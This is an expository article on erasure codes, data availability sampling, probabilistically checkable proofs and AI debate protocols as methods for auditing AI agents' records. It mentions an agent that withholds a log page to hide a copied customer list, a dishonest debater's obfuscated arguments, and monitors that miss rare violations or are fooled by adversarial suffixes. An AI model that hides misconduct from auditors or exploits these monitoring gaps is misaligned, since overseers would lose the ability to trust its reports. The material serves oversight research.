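An erasure code adds extra values to a record so that readers can restore missing ones. A common kind, the Reed-Solomon code, uses the fact that exactly one polynomial of degree below *k* passes through any *k* points, just as one line passes through two points. The writer treats *k* data values as a polynomial's heights at *k* positions, finds that polynomial and adds its heights at *k* more positions. Any *k* of the 2*k* values determine the polynomial and therefore all the other values.

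Suppose the data are 3 and 5, at positions 0 and 1. The line through them is 3 + 2*x*, so the next two values are 7 and 9. Someone who receives only 7 and 9 can redraw the line and recover 3 and 5. To hide the 3, the writer must withhold three of the four values, because any two would reveal it. In general, when *k* data values are extended to 2*k*, hiding even one means withholding at least *k* + 1 of the 2*k*, which is more than half.

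A reader who requests a value at random is therefore more likely than not to find it missing. The chance that 20 random requests all succeed is below (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

| | Plain record | Encoded record |
|---|---|---|
| Values in the record | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Values to withhold in order to hide one | 1 | 10,001 |
| Chance that 20 random requests notice | 0.2% | over 99.9999% |

The encoded record passes fewer than one in a million of the possible sets of 20 requests, even if the writer knows the code and chooses the gaps carefully.

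### Data availability sampling

Blockchains use this idea. A blockchain is a shared ledger to which participants add blocks of transactions. Full nodes download each block and check its transactions, while light clients download only a short header. A dishonest block producer can publish the header but withhold some of the data, possibly only a few bytes, so that nobody can show that the block contains an invalid transaction.

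*Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin, 2018) proposed that producers extend each block with an erasure code and that light clients request random pieces of the extended block. A hash in the header fixes the extended data before the requests arrive. A client accepts the block only if it receives every piece it requested.

A producer could still cheat by miscomputing the extra values. Those values then don't lie on the polynomial, and the missing data may be impossible to recover even if more than half of the pieces are available. With the simple code, proving this to a client takes as much data as the original block. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore arrange the data in a *k* × *k* square and extend every row and column to make a 2*k* × 2*k* square. A full node that finds a bad row can prove the error with pieces from that row alone.

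The drawback of the square is that a producer can hide data by withholding just over a quarter of the pieces instead of half. Fifteen random requests will include at least one withheld piece about 99% of the time. Reducing the chance of missing them all to below one in a million takes about 49 requests instead of 20.

Ethereum, a large public blockchain, has used data availability sampling since December 3, 2025 (Antoine, 2026, *PeerDAS Has Been Live for 8 Months*). It extends the data in one direction only. Each extended batch of data is split into 128 parts, any 64 of which can rebuild it (Consensys, *PeerDAS*). An ordinary node samples eight parts and alone would miss the absence of 65 parts about one time in 370, so the network relies on many nodes sampling different parts. To prevent wrongly computed extensions, the producer publishes a cryptographic commitment to a single polynomial,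 and anyone can check individual values against it.

*PANDAS* (2025) describes a planned larger version in which each node samples 73 cells, or 40 KB out of 140 MB. If a quarter of the cells were missing, the chance of all 73 samples succeeding would be less than one in a billion.

The security of the 2018 design also depends on other participants. Honest clients must together request enough pieces to rebuild the block. If each client makes ten requests from a 128 × 128 square, about 2,300 clients are needed for a 99% chance of this. At least one honest full node must then check the transactions and warn the clients about any violation. *Scaling Blockchains with Error Correction Codes* (2022) points out that requests must also be anonymous. A producer who can tell the clients apart could answer the first few in full, then stop before releasing enough pieces to rebuild the block. Those first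 clients would wrongly accept the block.

Sampling shows that the data are available, not that they are valid. In the database example, an erasure code could stop the agent from withholding page 12 of its record, but someone would still have to read page 12 to find the copied customer list.

### Proofs that a reader can check in a few places

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the 1990s, also covers the validity of a claim. It applies to any claim with a conventional proof that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. The writer encodes the proof in a longer form, still of polynomial length, and the reader checks a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correct proof of a true claim always passes, while any supposed proof of a false claim fails with probability at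 least one half.

Twenty independent repetitions therefore reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below one in a million. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) mentions a version in which each check reads only three bits. A universal input for these checks would be a text that passes most of them even though the claim is false, and the theorem proves that no such text exists.

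The linearity test, a building block of such proofs, also reads three bits. To encode the message 101, for example, the writer makes a table with an entry *f*(*x*) for every three-bit pattern *x*. The entry is 1 if the message has an odd number of 1s in the positions where *x* has a 1, and 0 otherwise.

| *x* | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

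Changing the middle bit of the message would change four of the eight entries. The tables of any two different messages of the same length differ in exactly half of their entries.

The reader must also check that the table is a valid encoding of *some* message. A valid table satisfies *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for all *x* and *y*, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The reader picks *x* and *y* at random, reads the three entries and checks the equation. For *x* = 110 and *y* = 011, the sum *x* + *y* is 101, and the entries 1, 1 and 0 pass. If a table differs from every valid table in at least a fraction δ of its entries, the test rejects it with probability at least δ.

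A table with only a few wrong entries often passes, but the reader can work around the errors. To find *f*(*z*), the reader picks a random *r* and adds *f*(*r*) and *f*(*z* + *r*) instead of reading *f*(*z*) directly. This gives the right value unless one of those two entries is wrong, so a cheat gains little by altering only the entry for *z*.

The reader can then test the message itself. Suppose it must satisfy 10,000 equations, each requiring certain bits to contain an odd or even number of 1s, and one equation fails. Checking one equation at random would find the failure one time in 10,000. Instead, the reader includes each equation with probability one half and adds up those included. The sum is another equation of the same kind, and a single table entry shows whether it holds. The sum fails when it includes an odd number of failed equations, which happens half the time whether one equation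 failed or several did.

This encoding is far too long for practical use, because a 100-bit message needs a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Proofs of the full theorem use polynomials to keep the length manageable. They also handle equations that multiply bits together, which can express any claim the theorem covers.

### Whether harm can be checked this way

These methods require an exact definition of the claim, because the encoding is built from the steps of a program that checks the claim. Someone with the whole record must compute the encoding, and the reader must be able to test whether it is valid.

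The claim "no outgoing message contained an entry from the customer table" could meet these conditions. "This action was harmful" has no exact definition, since copying a file may be harmful or routine depending on who asked for it and why. A company could instead use the exact claim "this classifier scored every action as safe". A few random checks could then confirm that the company ran the classifier correctly on the whole record, but the proof would still be valid if an adversarial suffix had fooled the classifier.

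Encoding a log doesn't make it accurate, since a false log can be encoded perfectly. The log must also be encoded before the check begins. Otherwise, a monitor that reads only part of it is guaranteed to reject it only if it differs in many places from every acceptable log, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* for a related kind of proof. An ordinary log with one violation may differ from a clean log in a single entry, so the monitor could miss it.

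Human judgment causes a deeper problem. Theorists model it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but that nobody can write as a program, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult one. The usual encodings extend a rule to points between the real cases, just as the polynomial has values between the data points. A program can compute those values, but a person can't judge a mathematical blend of two actions.

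Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, prove that no general method gives short, checkable arguments about computations that query a random black box. This holds even if the reader can question the writer and even if a cheating writer has limited computing power. Chen and colleagues give the intuition that if the result depends on every answer from the black box, the reader must check every answer. For example, "None of these 10,000 actions was harmful" depends on every action, because one harmful action makes it false.

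### Letting an opponent choose what to check

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, a second model looks for the mistake and shows the human judge where it is. In the database example, the opponent would read all 40 pages and point to page 12, and the judge would read only that page. The *m*/*N* limit on random audits doesn't apply because the opponent finds the violation and then selects the page.

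Debaters can also narrow down a long computation in stages. The first debater states what the computation had produced by its halfway point. If the final result is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first or second half, and the opponent chooses which half to examine next. After 20 rounds, only one step of a million-step computation is left for the judge to check. The original theory showed that a judge with limited time could settle very hard problems this way, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

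Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that assumption. In their doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited power. In one version, the first debater writes out the whole computation, the opponent points to a mistake, and the judge checks that place. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the computation is. These judgments train the models. After training, people accept the first model's output unless the second model objects.

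Human judges don't always agree, so another version treats each judgment as a probability. Suppose a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning excludes a study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of human raters would agree. If the opponent objects, the judge asks raters about that study and compares their answers with the prediction. The number of judgments is fixed for a given *K*, which measures how much small shifts in human opinion can change the final result. That number grows with *K*². With *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step.

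Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that such an argument can be too long for a model to write even when the model's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to go back to breaking claims into parts without writing out the whole argument.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

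Breaking a claim into parts allows a dishonest debater to use an obfuscated argument, which both debaters know is flawed although neither can find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. The opponent can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but choosing the right range would require factoring it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. If the debater splits the range under dispute into ten parts, three times in a row, and the opponent guesses a part each time, the chance of reaching the flaw is one in a thousand.

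The problem also occurs outside cryptography. In 2020 experiments, human debaters built arguments like this for wrong answers to physics questions, and the arguments were hard to tell from honest ones.

In the 2025 paper's alternative, the first debater, called the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and must predict whether that probability is too high or too low. The reward depends on the size of the error. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true while still being certain that one is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the same happens at the next level, the error falls to 1 point, so the prover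 gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

An estimator can also use low probabilities to attack a correct argument, so honest arguments must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning the majority means changing a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition.

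The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's computation also grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim, so a prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the first limit with random selection. The opponent may show that the argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or draw a subclaim at random to examine. If the first debater falsely claims that two thirds of studies support a conclusion, at least a quarter of those claims of support must be false, so each draw has at least a one in four chance of finding a lie. If the debater claims that 50 of 99 studies support it, one lie could change the result, and the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive.

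With ρ = 4 at each of three levels, one run finds a flaw with probability at least 1/64, and 293 independent runs find one 99% of the time. Checking everything could take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that, if human judgment is a black box, any protocol needs at least roughly ρᵈ queries, where *d* is the number of levels. A protocol that needs fewer would have to exploit some known structure in human judgments.

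This limit matters for rare violations. For the claim that none of 10,000 actions was harmful, ρ is 10,000, because a single changed answer reverses the conclusion. Random selection finds the harmful action one time in 10,000, as in an ordinary audit. Debate does better only if the opponent can recognize the harmful action and point to it. If the rules reject arguments this sensitive to a single answer, an honest debater can't defend the claim even when it is true.

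### Checking without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. They show that a reader can question a single untrusted model instead if changing a small share ε of the human judgments would not change the result. The reader then needs roughly 1/ε judgments. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) makes their protocols more efficient under the same condition.

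Chen and colleagues suggest achieving this robustness by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against individual mistakes, but the conclusion that no action was harmful can still depend on very few answers. If five people judge each of 10,000 actions, changing three of the 50,000 answers can reverse it.

| Method | Who selects what to check | Main condition |
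|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent | The debaters can write out the full argument |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | The argument is stable and splits into few parts |
| Li and colleagues' debate | The opponent, partly at random | The argument is stable |
| Chen and colleagues' spot checks | The reader, at random | A small share of wrong judgments can't change the result |

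### Experiments with judges

Experiments on debate mostly test the simpler question of whether a judge reaches better answers after reading arguments from both sides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier studies that compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

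*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adjusted for judges' prior beliefs, since a judge who already knows the answer doesn't need the debate. It found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on weaker AI judges. Without that adjustment, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (*p* = 0.068). Neither change is strong evidence by itself, because the rise was barely significant at the usual 0.05 level and the fall was not significant.

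*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps AI judges that reward stronger models during training. It also describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger. The judge in the 2026 experiment sees the problem, the proposed answer and the critic's argument. The result supports giving a judge a critic, but the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can rely on reading only the step that an opponent selects.
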